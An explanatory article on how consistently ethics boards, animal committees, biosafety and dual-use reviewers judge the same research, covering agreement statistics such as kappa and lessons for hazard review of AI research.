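# Consistent hazard review for AI research: lessons from ethics boards and biosafety committees

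## What review committees decide and how their agreement is measured

Hazard review means judging, before anyone runs or publishes research, whether it could cause harm and what to do about that. Universities and hospitals have done this for decades. Ethics boards review research on people, animal committees review research on animals, and biosafety committees review work with engineered genetic material and, usually, other biological hazards. AI conferences and laboratories now make similar judgments about papers and experiments that might help someone cause harm.

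Two competent committees reviewing the same proposal often reach different decisions. How much this matters depends on what they disagree about and how often they would agree by chance.

### Ethics boards

In the United States, an ethics board is called an institutional review board (IRB). It works under the Common Rule, the regulation on human subjects that federal departments share. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires each board to have at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one mainly outside it, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. Outside experts can advise the board but cannot vote.

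The board can approve a study, require changes, or reject it. If it rejects the study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. Studies with no more than minimal risk can get a faster review by the chair or an experienced member alone. That person can approve the study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

Before approving a study, a US ethics board must find, among other things, that the study keeps risks to participants low, that the likely benefits and knowledge justify those risks, and that participants will give informed consent. HHS instructs boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. This exclusion is important for AI because it means boards don't assess whether someone could later misuse the published results.

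The British equivalent is the research ethics committee. The Health Research Authority, which runs the service in England and coordinates it with the other UK nations, counts 84 of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes English committees of up to eighteen members that meet once a month and review about six studies in four hours. At least a third of members are lay members, according to the Medical Research Council's guide *Understanding health research*. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), a project that needs review cannot start without a favourable opinion. British committees also have slightly more discretion than American ones, since they may consider how researchers will protect the interests of the general public, although participants still come first.

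A British research ethics committee gives a favourable, provisional (revise and resubmit) or unfavourable opinion. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016) reports that 71% of first reviews by full committees in 2015 ended in a provisional opinion, 24% in a favourable one and 5% in an unfavourable one. Most of the favourable opinions carried minor conditions, and 99.9% of the provisional ones became favourable after the applicants revised. Committees therefore rarely refuse a study, and mostly influence it through the changes they request.

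### Animal committees and biosafety committees

Two sets of US rules govern animal committees. The federal animal welfare regulations, in eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, call for a chair and at least two other members, including a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution. The Public Health Service has a stricter policy. As NIH's *Guidelines for Animal Care and Use Committee Membership* (2025) set out, it raises the minimum to five and adds a practising animal researcher and a nonscientist. (NIH is the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research.)

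The committee checks that procedures minimize pain and distress, that the researcher has looked for alternatives to painful procedures, and that the work does not needlessly repeat earlier experiments. It can approve a proposal, require changes or withhold approval, and the institution's managers cannot approve work that the committee has not approved. As with ethics boards, one designated member may review a proposal alone unless another member asks for full review. The designated member can approve the proposal or require changes, but only the full committee can withhold approval.

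Biosafety committees grew out of molecular biologists' worry that engineered organisms might escape. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, recounts how researchers who had learned to recombine DNA from different bacteria called in 1974 for a voluntary halt to their own experiments. Two years later, an NIH advisory committee published guidelines that required funded institutions to set up biosafety committees. Most of these committees now also oversee other dangerous biology, such as the storage of deadly pathogens, although NIH policy has not required it.

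Under the 2024 edition of its guidelines, NIH requires a biosafety committee to have at least five members, two of them unaffiliated people who represent the surrounding community. The committee assesses the facilities, procedures and staff training, and independently assesses how tightly the laboratory must contain the work. Containment runs from level 1, for harmless strains of *E. coli*, to level 4, for agents like Ebola. Biosafety reviewers therefore give a graded verdict, which the other committees do not, so two reviewers can both approve a project but disagree about the level.

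NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the current guidelines and extend review to unmodified human pathogens, toxins and prions. The draft would let one or a few members approve certain lower-risk classes of work on the committee's behalf. The current rules forbid this, according to a table of the changes from NIH (2026). Every committee would also have to write its minutes on the same template and post them on a public website, which could be the most useful part of the draft for anyone who wants to compare committees. The comment period closed on October 19, and a June timetable from NIH (2026) scheduled the final policy for fall 2026.

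### Hazard review of AI research

Resnik distinguishes biosafety, which deals with accidents, from biosecurity, which deals with deliberate misuse. Research is "dual use" when people could use its results for good or harm. One of Resnik's examples is a published study on how to make poliovirus from sequence data and mail-order supplies.

Much AI research is also dual-use but involves no human participants, animals or microbes, so none of the three committees would see it. Hazard review of AI research tries to fill that gap. A laboratory may do it before training a model or running an experiment, and a conference may do it before publishing a paper. Much like the older committees, reviewers can approve the work, approve it with changes (such as withholding the code or warning affected companies first), or stop it.

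Suppose a team writes a program to find prompts that make chatbots ignore their safeguards. This would ordinarily count as safety research, because developers can run the program on their own models and fix the weaknesses it exposes. But attackers can run it too, perhaps before the developers finish those fixes. A reviewer has to ask whether the team's paper includes working prompts, whether the team has warned the developers, and how much the work would help a capable attacker beyond what is already public.

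Suppose another team trains a model to catch its own mistakes during long tasks and presents this as safety work, arguing that a model that makes fewer errors is safer. That may well be true, but the training also makes the model better at long tasks in general, including harmful ones. The work is therefore capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI systems able to do more, whether or not that is the team's aim. The safety label can mislead even when the team is honest. A reviewer who relies on the abstract will probably approve the paper, but one who asks what the training newly enables the model to do may want evidence that safety improved more than general ability did.

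### Verdicts, reasons and changes

Committees reviewing the chatbot program could disagree over the verdict, the reasons for it, or the changes required. They disagree over the verdict if one approves the program with changes and another refuses it. They disagree over the reasons if both approve it with changes, but one is worried about attackers and the other about the privacy of people whose chats the team used for testing. A record of verdicts alone would not show that disagreement. Committees that share a verdict and a reason can still require different changes. For example, both may be worried about attackers, but one wants the working prompts deleted and the other wants developers to have ninety days' notice.

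Trace and Kolstoe report that earlier studies of ethics committees found final opinions fairly consistent but the reasons behind them often inconsistent. The consistency of opinions is only limited reassurance, because around seven in ten first opinions in Britain are provisional, and committees that nearly all ask for revisions will easily match each other. Researchers have to respond to the specific revisions, which may depend on which committee was available. Trace and Kolstoe consider inconsistent reasons even more troubling when the opinion is unfavourable, because they suggest that a committee may be refusing on intuition.

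Verdicts are much easier to count than reasons or changes. To compare those, someone has to read the minutes and sort free-text comments into themes, and how much agreement they find depends partly on how narrow the themes are.

### Noise and bias

Disagreement between committees is a sign of noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Bias is an error that all the judges share. Noise and bias need different remedies, and comparing committees' judgments reveals only noise.

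Suppose a project needs containment level 3. If half the committees reviewing it choose level 2 and the other half choose level 4, every decision is wrong but the average is right, so the error is pure noise. If all of them choose level 2, they agree completely but are wrong in the same direction, so the error is pure bias. Each committee is off by one level in both cases.

Greater consistency can reduce safety. Suppose an experiment requires level 3 protection, but only half the committees choose level 3 and the other half choose level 2. If a training course then leads every committee to choose level 2, they will all agree, but twice as many laboratories will work with too little protection.

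Committees can share errors of this sort without being careless. Every US ethics board that follows the Common Rule will leave the long-range misuse of a study's findings out of its review. A hundred such boards could unanimously approve a study that is harmless to its participants but dangerous in its results, and each would have done its job correctly. For a hazard review concerned mainly with misuse, their agreement would be no evidence that the study is safe.

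A noise audit gives several reviewers the same cases to measure how much their judgments differ. The Health Research Authority's Shared Ethical Debate is in effect a noise audit. As Trace and Kolstoe describe it, the authority sends around twenty committees a real application that has already received its final opinion, then compares their minutes. Another form is duplicate review, in which two committees independently judge the same proposal or paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) applies the term "noise audit" to an experiment of this type at the AI conference NeurIPS. Neither form can detect bias unless the organisers include some cases whose right answer they know by other means. Such cases are hard to find for research hazards because most of the feared harms have not happened.

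### Correcting agreement for chance

When hazards are rare, the rate at which two committees agree is a nearly useless score for a noise audit. Suppose two committees each read the same 100 proposals and flag the ones they think need a second, specialised review. Each flags 10, and 4 of the flagged proposals are the same. The committees agree on 88 proposals, but 84 of those are proposals that neither committee flagged.

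| | Committee B flags | Committee B does not flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committee A flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Committee A does not flag | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The committees agree on 88% of the proposals, counting the 4 that both flagged and the 84 that neither did. If each committee had picked its 10 proposals at random, both would flag a given proposal with probability 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, and both would pass it with probability 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%. They would therefore still agree on 82% of proposals on average.

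Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the committees got beyond that point:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, so the two committees achieved a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

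Raw agreement is misleading because it mostly counts harmless proposals that neither committee flagged. If the committees had flagged none of the same proposals, they would still have agreed on 80 out of 100, and kappa would have been −0.11. If each had flagged only 2 proposals, again with none in common, raw agreement would have been 96%. But 88% agreement would be a good result if each committee flagged half of the proposals, because they would agree on only 50% by chance, and kappa would be 0.76.

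The same correction applies to three-way verdicts. If two British committees chose their opinions at random, in the 2015 proportions, they would agree about 56% of the time, mostly because both chose "provisional".

Kappa also has weaknesses, especially when flags are few. In the example, one more shared flag would raise it from 0.33 to 0.44, and one fewer would lower it to 0.22, so an audit of 100 proposals with a handful of flags gives only a rough estimate. If neither committee flags anything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. It helps to report the overlap as well. Of the 16 proposals that received at least one flag, only 4 were flagged by both committees. A laboratory that relied on committee A alone would have missed 6 proposals that committee B flagged. The laboratory cannot learn from either kappa or the overlap which committee was right about those 6.

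## What happened when several boards reviewed the same study

Researchers have compared boards in two ways. Some sent the same proposal to several boards to see how much their answers would differ. Others were seeking approval for a study at many hospitals or clinics, and recorded what the board at each one asked for. The planned comparisons are easier to interpret because the organisers controlled what every board saw.

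### Flawed protocols at 22 ethics boards

In an early planned comparison, published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three protocols (written study plans) to 32 ethics boards at major universities with medical colleges. Twenty-two boards took part and documented their judgments. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had flaws in its scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form. Goldman and Katz therefore knew in advance that a careful board should object, which is unusual in this kind of research.

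The boards' judgments varied, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but differed on which deficiencies they found. Later accounts disagree about whether the boards mostly refused the protocols or often approved them. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a board can accept a study's design and still send the protocol back over its consent form. That board would appear to have done its job in a tally of verdicts, since the study did not go ahead as submitted. But the board missed the design flaw, and a researcher could have fixed the consent form as asked and resubmitted the same flawed design.

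The chair of one participating board rejected the paper's conclusion that boards needed more regulation to make them consistent, and also denied that judging scientific design was part of a board's job. Goldman and Katz, who thought it was, disputed the criticism.

The chair's second point is more damaging. If boards have no duty to assess design, then approving a flawed design is not a mistake, and part of the inconsistency that Goldman and Katz found is a disagreement about what boards are for. Eleven years later, Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, writing as members of the American Psychological Association's committee on research standards, reported in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (1993) that the committee itself was divided on the question.

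A good argument for Goldman and Katz's view is that a study too badly designed to answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. Some boards already reasoned this way. The National Academies summary describes one hospital board that deferred 13 of 168 new protocols in a year. One of its reasons was that a design seemed unlikely to answer the research question, which made it hard to weigh risks against benefits.

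Animal committees have the same problem, and even descriptions of their rules conflict. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a 2001 comment in the journal *Animal Welfare*, says US guidelines require these committees to consider the quality of the research design. *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, a 2025 review of the empirical studies, says the United States does not require them to assess scientific validity. Committees that interpret their duties differently can reach different verdicts on a protocol even when they notice the same things in it.

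Another limitation of Goldman and Katz's design is that all three protocols were bad. A board that refused everything would have looked perfect, so the experiment could show whether boards missed problems but not whether they invented them.

### 150 animal protocols, reviewed twice

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, recruited a random sample of 50 US animal research committees. Each committee submitted the three animal behaviour protocols it had reviewed most recently, and another participating committee reviewed them independently. This gave 150 real protocols with two verdicts each. The second committee could approve a protocol as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision until it had more information, or reject it.

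The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated. The committees agreed no more often than expected by chance, even when the research involved painful procedures or ended in the animals' deaths.

Plous and Herzog also found that when one committee disapproved a protocol, the other had usually approved it. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it follows almost automatically from the home committees' high approval rate. Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, report that the committees in the study had approved 98% of their own protocols. That leaves about three of the 150 that a home committee had not approved, so nearly every protocol that a second committee turned down had to be one that its home committee had approved.

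The 98% figure also makes the missing correlation a little less surprising. Two sets of decisions can correlate only if both vary, and the home committees' decisions hardly varied between approval and refusal. They differed mostly in whether the committee had attached conditions. The study is strong evidence that a home committee's approval does little to predict what another committee would decide. It is weaker evidence that committees cannot tell an unacceptable experiment from an acceptable one, because the home committees had judged so few of the protocols unacceptable.

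The second committees were also harsher than the first. Harshness on its own would lower agreement, but it would not destroy the correlation. Suppose home committees approve one protocol as written, approve another with conditions and defer a third. If the second committees are all exactly one step stricter, they will approve the first with conditions, defer the second and reject the third. The two sets of verdicts match on none of the protocols, yet the ranking is identical, and anyone who knew about the extra step could convert one set into the other. Plous and Herzog found no such ranking, and they concluded that harsher second opinions could explain only part of their result. (Harshness can still help to hide a ranking when the first verdicts are bunched at the lenient end, as these were.)

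It is less clear why the second committees were harsher. One explanation is favouritism. Committees rated the quality of their own protocols much more favourably than outside reviewers did, and Hansen and colleagues think the committees' membership is to blame. At 21 leading research institutions, animal researchers made up 67% of the average committee and held 93% of the chairs. These members may not want to criticise colleagues who will later vote on their own experiments. Two of the paper's three authors list People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, as their affiliation, but the membership figures come from the institutions' own filings. The figures don't show whether committees with more animal researchers approve more protocols, and Hansen and colleagues leave that question to later work.

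An innocent explanation for the disagreement is that the home committees knew more. They could ask the researcher what an unclear passage meant, and they may have known the laboratory for years. The second committee had only the written protocol, which was often poor. Reviewers judged 61% of the protocols to be hard to understand, badly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (Rice, 2011) reports that reviewers mostly or entirely failed to understand about 35% of them. If two committees each have to guess what the researchers plan to do, some of their disagreement will come from guessing differently.

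Both explanations are probably partly true, and the study cannot separate them. When an AI laboratory reviews its own experiments, its reviewers, like the home committee, know the work better than outsiders would and have more reason to be lenient.

Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, notes that Plous and Herzog's committees disagreed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except how much pain the animals would feel. Pain was also the only aspect for which the committees had detailed criteria. Those criteria may explain the agreement, or pain may simply be easier to judge than the value of an experiment. In 1989 Rebecca Dresser had 32 animal committees review four invented protocols, and her results point to the second explanation. The committees broadly agreed that the protocols needed changes to reduce pain and distress,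 but agreed less about how to assess whether the work justified using animals at all.

### Three exercises with English committees

The most detailed evidence on boards' reasons, as opposed to their verdicts, comes from England. Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes from two rounds of the Health Research Authority's Shared Ethical Debate and from one independent experiment.

Shared Ethical Debate 19 had fifteen committees review a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Shared Ethical Debate 20 had twenty committees review a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share a bed with their parents. In both, the committees knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers.

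The independent experiment was closer to ordinary review. Chris Gale and colleagues wanted to run a trial called WHEAT, which would test whether doctors should withhold milk feeds from premature babies around the time of a blood transfusion. They submitted it to twelve committees using the "mystery shopper" method from market research, so no committee knew that the others had it or that anyone was studying their response. A researcher attended six of the meetings, and four of the other committees accepted an offer to talk by telephone.

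| Exercise | Committees | Favourable | Provisional | Unfavourable | Concerns raised per committee | Average consistency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared Ethical Debate 19 | 15 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 9 to 37 | 0.23 |
| Shared Ethical Debate 20 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 14 to 43 | 0.35 |
| WHEAT, first opinion | 12 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 to 29 | 0.32 |

Earlier research, including systematic reviews by Edwards and colleagues (2007) and by Abbott and Grady (2011), found final opinions fairly consistent. The verdicts in the table only modestly support that finding. Two committees drawn at random from the fifteen that reviewed the herbal medicine trial would have given the same opinion 49% of the time. The figure is 61% for the sleep boxes and 68% for the first opinions on WHEAT. There is no useful way to correct these figures for chance, because kappa, the usual correction, measures how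 similarly two judges sort many cases, and each exercise had only one case.

The committees also refused these studies far more often than the usual 5%, with 40% turning down the herbal medicine trial and 25% the sleep boxes. The choice of studies must explain some of this. Many committees doubted whether a placebo control makes sense in a trial of alternative medicine, and Trace and Kolstoe call the herbal trial particularly contentious.

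The committees could not question the researchers, which probably also affected their decisions. Two-thirds of the committees worried that infections might worsen or that side effects might go unnoticed, although the researchers had tried to address both in their documents. Five wanted evidence that the UK medicines regulator had approved the herbs. A short conversation might have resolved such points, and Trace and Kolstoe cite an earlier study in which researchers who attended the meeting were more likely to receive a provisional opinion than an unfavourable one. The exercises therefore overstate how often a real applicant would be refused. But all fifteen committees reviewed the study without the researchers present, and Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why six refused it and nine did not.

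The reasons for refusal were clearer in the sleep box minutes. The five committees that gave unfavourable opinions did so on safety grounds or because the study would recruit vulnerable young mothers. Other committees discussed the same mothers and thought the research needed to include them. Apart from the reasons for refusal, the committees' comments covered a wide range of matters. Twelve of the twenty committees commented on typos, grammar, formatting or titles in the participant information sheet, and ten commented on the scientific justification for the study.

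WHEAT produced the most informative disagreement, because Gale and colleagues had built four debatable features into the trial and planned to defend them. The trial would identify and randomise babies through their electronic records. The information sheet was only two pages long. It mentioned that taking part in research might itself be beneficial. Consent was opt-out, so babies would be enrolled unless their parents objected.

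None of the twelve committees queried the use of electronic records. One queried the short information sheet and then accepted the argument for it. Nine objected to the statement about benefits, and eight of those accepted different wording. The committees divided mainly over opt-out consent, which all of them raised. The three that eventually refused the trial all considered opt-out consent ethically invalid, and two of them indicated that it would be wrong in any randomised trial.

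One committee had refused immediately, and another had approved the trial outright. Of the ten that asked for a written response, eight then approved it and two refused. (Trace and Kolstoe write in their discussion section that every provisional opinion became favourable, which contradicts their results.) The final count was nine in favour and three against, so two randomly chosen committees would have agreed only 59% of the time. Agreement fell after the committees heard the researchers' answers because the provisional opinions had hidden differences that appeared once each committee had to decide.

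WHEAT also differs somewhat from normal review. Applicants usually give in when a committee insists on something, but Gale and colleagues deliberately held out, so they measured what committees would do if pressed. For an applicant who really needed opt-out consent, the decision would have depended on the committee, with a one in four chance of refusal.

The exercises have their own distortions. Some committees seem to have overcompensated because they knew it was an exercise, while others made surprisingly few comments, perhaps because they had real applications waiting. All the evidence also comes from the minutes, which varied in quality. Although every committee used the same template, some minutes recorded "No issues were raised in this area" under a heading and then listed issues from that area as reasons for the decision.

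### What the consistency score measures

To measure how much committees' concerns overlapped, Trace and Kolstoe sorted every comment in the minutes into themes. They called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the committees had raised it, although their lists also include themes that exactly half had raised. The herbal medicine trial produced 130 themes, of which only eight qualified as top themes, and the sleep boxes produced 87, of which only fourteen qualified.

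A committee's score is the number of top themes it raised divided by the number of all themes it raised:

consistency score = top themes raised / all themes raised

A committee that raised only widely shared concerns would score 1, and one that raised none of them would score 0. The average of 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial means that fewer than a quarter of a typical committee's concerns were shared by most other committees. Across all three exercises, only one committee scored above 0.5. It reviewed WHEAT, and six of its ten themes were top themes.

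Judging by these figures, an applicant who receives twenty-odd points can expect that another committee would have left most of them out. Trace and Kolstoe conclude that committees spend much of their time on matters that similar committees do not consider ethical problems.

The score is a badly flawed measure of how good a committee is, though. Suppose a committee reviewing the herbal medicine trial raises ten concerns, four of which are top themes. It scores 0.40. Then one member, a pharmacist, notices that the herbs interact dangerously with a common heart drug, which no other committee has spotted. Adding this eleventh concern lowers the committee's score to 0.36. A trivial comment about the font would have lowered the score by the same amount. The committee could get a perfect score by deleting everything except the four concerns that most other committees had raised.

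Trace and Kolstoe write that dividing by all themes corrects for how many a committee raised. Their own results suggest that it rewards committees for raising few. In each Shared Ethical Debate exercise, the committee with the highest score can be set beside the one that raised the most themes:

| Exercise | Committee | All themes raised | Top themes raised | Score | Share of top themes found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
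| 19 | Highest score | 9 | 4 of 8 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 19 | Most themes | 37 | 7 of 8 | 0.19 | 88% |
| 20 | Highest score | 16 | 7 of 14 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 20 | Most themes | 43 | 13 of 14 | 0.30 | 93% |

In both exercises, the highest-scoring committee missed half of the concerns that its peers shared, while the committee with the longest list raised nearly all of them and scored much lower. Trace and Kolstoe suggest that a committee far out of line with the others might need training or mentoring. If this score were used to decide which committees need training, a thorough committee could end up learning to notice fewer concerns.

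The score also depends on how analysts sort the comments into themes. The herbal medicine minutes produced 37 themes about updates and clarifications to the participant information sheet. Merging those into five would have reduced each committee's total, put more themes past the halfway mark and raised the scores, even if every committee had behaved the same way. This makes it risky to compare scores across exercises, even though the gap between the herbal medicine trial and the other two was statistically significant. Trace and Kolstoe also advise comparing committees within an exercise, but their reason is that some studies are more contentious than others.

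The trouble with unique concerns is especially serious in hazard review, because a large part of the reason for using several reviewers is to catch dangers that only one specialist recognises. An audit of hazard reviewers would do better to report both the share of common concerns that each reviewer found and the number of concerns that only that reviewer raised, and then have someone read the unique concerns to see which were real.

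### Studies that needed many approvals

Different committees rarely review the same proposal unless researchers ask them to, as Goldman and Katz did, or the study runs at many sites, each with its own board. In multi-site studies, the reviews are real, the researchers can answer questions, and the boards' demands affect the study.

*An HIV Prevention Protocol Reviewed at 15 National Sites* (2008) describes how fifteen boards reviewed one such study. All fifteen agreed that its first phase was exempt from review under the federal rules. Eleven sent the second phase to the full board, while four gave it to the chair or a designated member. Two boards had no substantial concerns, and the other thirteen raised 82, about six each. Only about 12% of these were editorial, and most of the rest were about the young people taking part or how the researchers would run their surveys and interviews.

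The pattern is reasonable in some ways, since the boards were unanimous about the easy case and divided on the harder one. But most of their concerns came from the standard list for research on individuals, and they seldom looked beyond the individual participant, even though the project was about prevention in communities. This may be a bias that all the boards shared.

Larger studies show a similar pattern. Rice, an anesthesiologist, describes several in an essay arguing that ethics boards are so burdensome that they push researchers towards animal experiments. One was a study of the quality of cancer care at 65 institutions. Boards at Harvard, the research institute RAND and the National Cancer Institute had already approved the protocol and consent form. Twenty of the 65 local boards still required changes to the protocol, causing delays of more than a year, and 35 required changes to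 the consent form. Six wanted the researchers to get active consent from each patient's doctor before contacting the patient, which severely limited recruitment.

That last demand shows how differences between boards can damage the research. If some hospitals let researchers write to patients directly and others make them go through the doctor, the patients in the study will differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to their care.

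Many of the other changes achieved very little. In a multi-site trial on Parkinson's disease that Rice cites, 76% of the changes to the consent form inserted the institution's standard language. The boards made no substantive changes to the protocol, and the process cost more than $100,000. Such editing may not help participants. A much broader survey by Bradford Gray and colleagues covered boards at 61 US institutions in the 1970s. According to the National Academies summary, it found no significant difference in average readability or completeness between the original consent forms and the boards' modified versions.

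Green and colleagues (2006) took an observational study to 43 clinics. In a passage that Rice quotes, they concluded that the system's costs and delays "paradoxically decrease protection of human subjects", and they recommended central or shared review. Rice chose these studies to support a complaint, and the people who kept the records in them were mostly applicants. Applicants are less likely to notice a harm that a board's question prevented than a year's delay, because a prevented harm leaves nothing to record.

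Boards can disagree in this way even when they are near each other and under the same laws. Rosnow and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Stephen Ceci and others in which one university often approved a proposal without amendments while another in the same city amended or refused the same text.

*Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* (2024) shows that boards still differed when reviewing PARITY, a clinical study in lower- and middle-income countries. It has information on the boards at up to 67 sites. About three-quarters of the boards required review by the full committee, and about the same share would waive consent. A third wanted a legal review of the protocol, and 23% wanted a data-sharing agreement. Only 18% would rely on another institution's approval without a local review.

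PARITY is especially useful because it includes sites that never joined the study. Boards would waive consent at 82% of the sites that took part, but at only 47% of those that did not. They required a legal review at 24% of the participating sites and 52% of the others. These are associations, and sites may have stayed out for other reasons. Still, they point to a weakness in almost every multi-site comparison, because researchers normally count only the demands of boards that eventually approved the study. If the most demanding boards tend to keep their institutions out, the published record makes boards look more alike than they are.

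Multi-site reviews also have no controls. A board that meets late in the process may see a protocol that earlier boards have already improved. Hospitals serve different patients under different laws, so local review is supposed to produce some of the variation. When six boards out of 65 insist on the doctor's consent, the numbers alone don't show whether those boards were needlessly strict or knew something relevant about their patients.

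### Which committee was right

The same problem affects the planned comparisons, although local circumstances are a weaker excuse for disagreement there. Nine English committees accepted opt-out consent for premature babies and three called it invalid, but the majority could still be wrong about the ethics.

Goldman and Katz came closest to a test with a right answer, because they chose protocols with known flaws. Another way to get an independent standard is to have a second group re-examine approved research. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a US government inquiry, did this in the 1990s with 125 protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded. Two people read the documents for each protocol and rated their ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). They gave 68% of the protocols a 1 or 2, 18% a 3, and 14% a 4 or 5. Every protocol rated 4 or 5 involved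 more than minimal risk.

The reasons for the poor ratings were substantial. Some consent forms suggested that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was very unlikely, and some studies included people whose capacity to decide was in doubt. These specific faults are better evidence of failure than a split vote because others can check them. However, the ratings are still a second opinion from readers who, like Plous and Herzog's harsher second committees, worked only from documents.

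Evidence about what happened to the participants or animals afterwards would settle the matter. Varga reviewed 19 empirical studies of animal committees and found much about their membership and procedures, but almost nothing about how well they protect animals. The few studies of outcomes counted approvals or checked whether researchers complied.

Varga proposes using the animals' suffering as a measure, and European law has made this more practical. Since 2013, EU rules have required a severity classification for each procedure before the experiment and a report afterwards of the severity each animal experienced. Two committees that disagreed about the expected pain could, in principle, use these reports to see which had been closer.

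## How biosafety and dual-use reviewers rate the same project

Reviewers of dangerous biology can rarely check their judgments against anything like the severity reports on animal experiments, but researchers can still measure whether those reviewers agree with one another.

The main evidence concerns dual-use research of concern (DURC), life-science research whose results someone could readily misapply to do serious harm. US institutions that do such work must have it assessed by a group of at least five people, called an institutional review entity. Much as an AI hazard reviewer would, its members ask who might misuse the results, how, and with what consequences, whereas ordinary biosafety committees concentrate on containment.

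In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced dual-use reviewers and 49 students to assess the same four projects. All four were real entries in iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams spend a summer engineering organisms. The 49 students had recently competed in iGEM themselves.

### Four projects and one form

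Greene and colleagues ran a pilot survey with other experts to find varied projects that raised enough concern to merit review.

| Project | What the team wanted to do | What could go wrong | Experts who would stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insect Vectors | Protect crops by having insects spread viruses that attack bacteria | Others could adapt the method to spread harmful viruses of this kind | 2 of 8 |
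| Non-canonical AAs | Build proteins from amino acids outside the standard set | Others could design new toxins, or order dangerous DNA that suppliers' screening misses | None |
| Immune Escape | Make a fungus deadlier to cockroaches by helping it evade their immune systems | Others could enhance other pathogens in the same way | None |
| Psilocybin | Engineer *E. coli* to make a psychedelic drug cheaply for mental health research | Theft, crime and accidental exposure | 1 of 8 |

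None of these projects would have needed a formal dual-use review under the US rules of the time, because none involved an agent, toxin or type of experiment on the government's lists. The results therefore apply best to research that such lists don't cover.

Reviewers received four to eight pages on each project, condensed from the team's safety form. They did not see iGEM's assessment of the project. They answered questions about the nature, size and likelihood of the possible harms and benefits, using a form based on the government's 2014 guidance for institutions, and then rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

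Finally, the reviewers considered eight safeguards: more training, more monitoring, better biosafety, better biosecurity, a study of countermeasures, a plan for communicating the results, changes to the experiment, and stopping the project. For each safeguard, they chose one of four answers, from "not necessary" to "the team should not continue without this strategy". Greene and colleagues counted the two stronger answers as endorsing the safeguard. Each expert assessed two projects on average, and each project had 8 to 11 expert reviewers.

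### How far the experts agreed

For two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale, but a single outlying reviewer can produce a range that wide. The average ratings were also little help in ranking the projects. Reviewers rated Immune Escape lower than the other three, whose averages were statistically indistinguishable.

The safeguards give better evidence because the result includes every pair of experts. Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project agreed on 60% of the eight safeguards. On two of these, modifying the project and stopping it, they agreed 81% of the time, since experts seldom wanted either. On the other six they agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had decided by tossing a coin.

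The experts' overall agreement of 60% is barely above chance. They endorsed 2.43 of the eight safeguards on average, or about 30%. If two experts each endorsed safeguards at random at that rate, both would endorse a given safeguard 9% of the time and both would leave it out 48% of the time, so they would agree about 58% of the time. The observed 60% therefore gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.05. This is a rough calculation from published averages, but small changes in the inputs would not turn it into good agreement.

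The experts' choices weren't random, though. More than 80% wanted better biosecurity for the Psilocybin project, presumably to stop people stealing the drug. Agreement on safeguards was 70% for that project, compared with 50% for Insect Vectors.

Reviewers who saw more risk in a project also tended to endorse more safeguards. The correlation was 0.49, so differences in perceived risk account for only about a quarter of the variation in how many safeguards reviewers endorsed. Even if a laboratory trained its reviewers to give the same risk score, they could still demand quite different precautions.

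The widest disagreement was about the field as a whole. Greene and colleagues gave everyone the government's definition of DURC and asked what percentage of current synthetic biology research could meet it. Experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%. Greene and colleagues think the large majority of this research has little or no DURC potential, but many of the people they surveyed disagreed.

### Experts and students

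Experts rated the projects as less risky than students did, with an average rating of 2.32 compared with 2.93, and endorsed fewer safeguards. The gap was largest for the Psilocybin project, which experts rated 1.80 and students rated 3.50. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. They also suspect that experts know more about what safeguards cost and expect more projects to fail, because they have seen many promising ideas fail.

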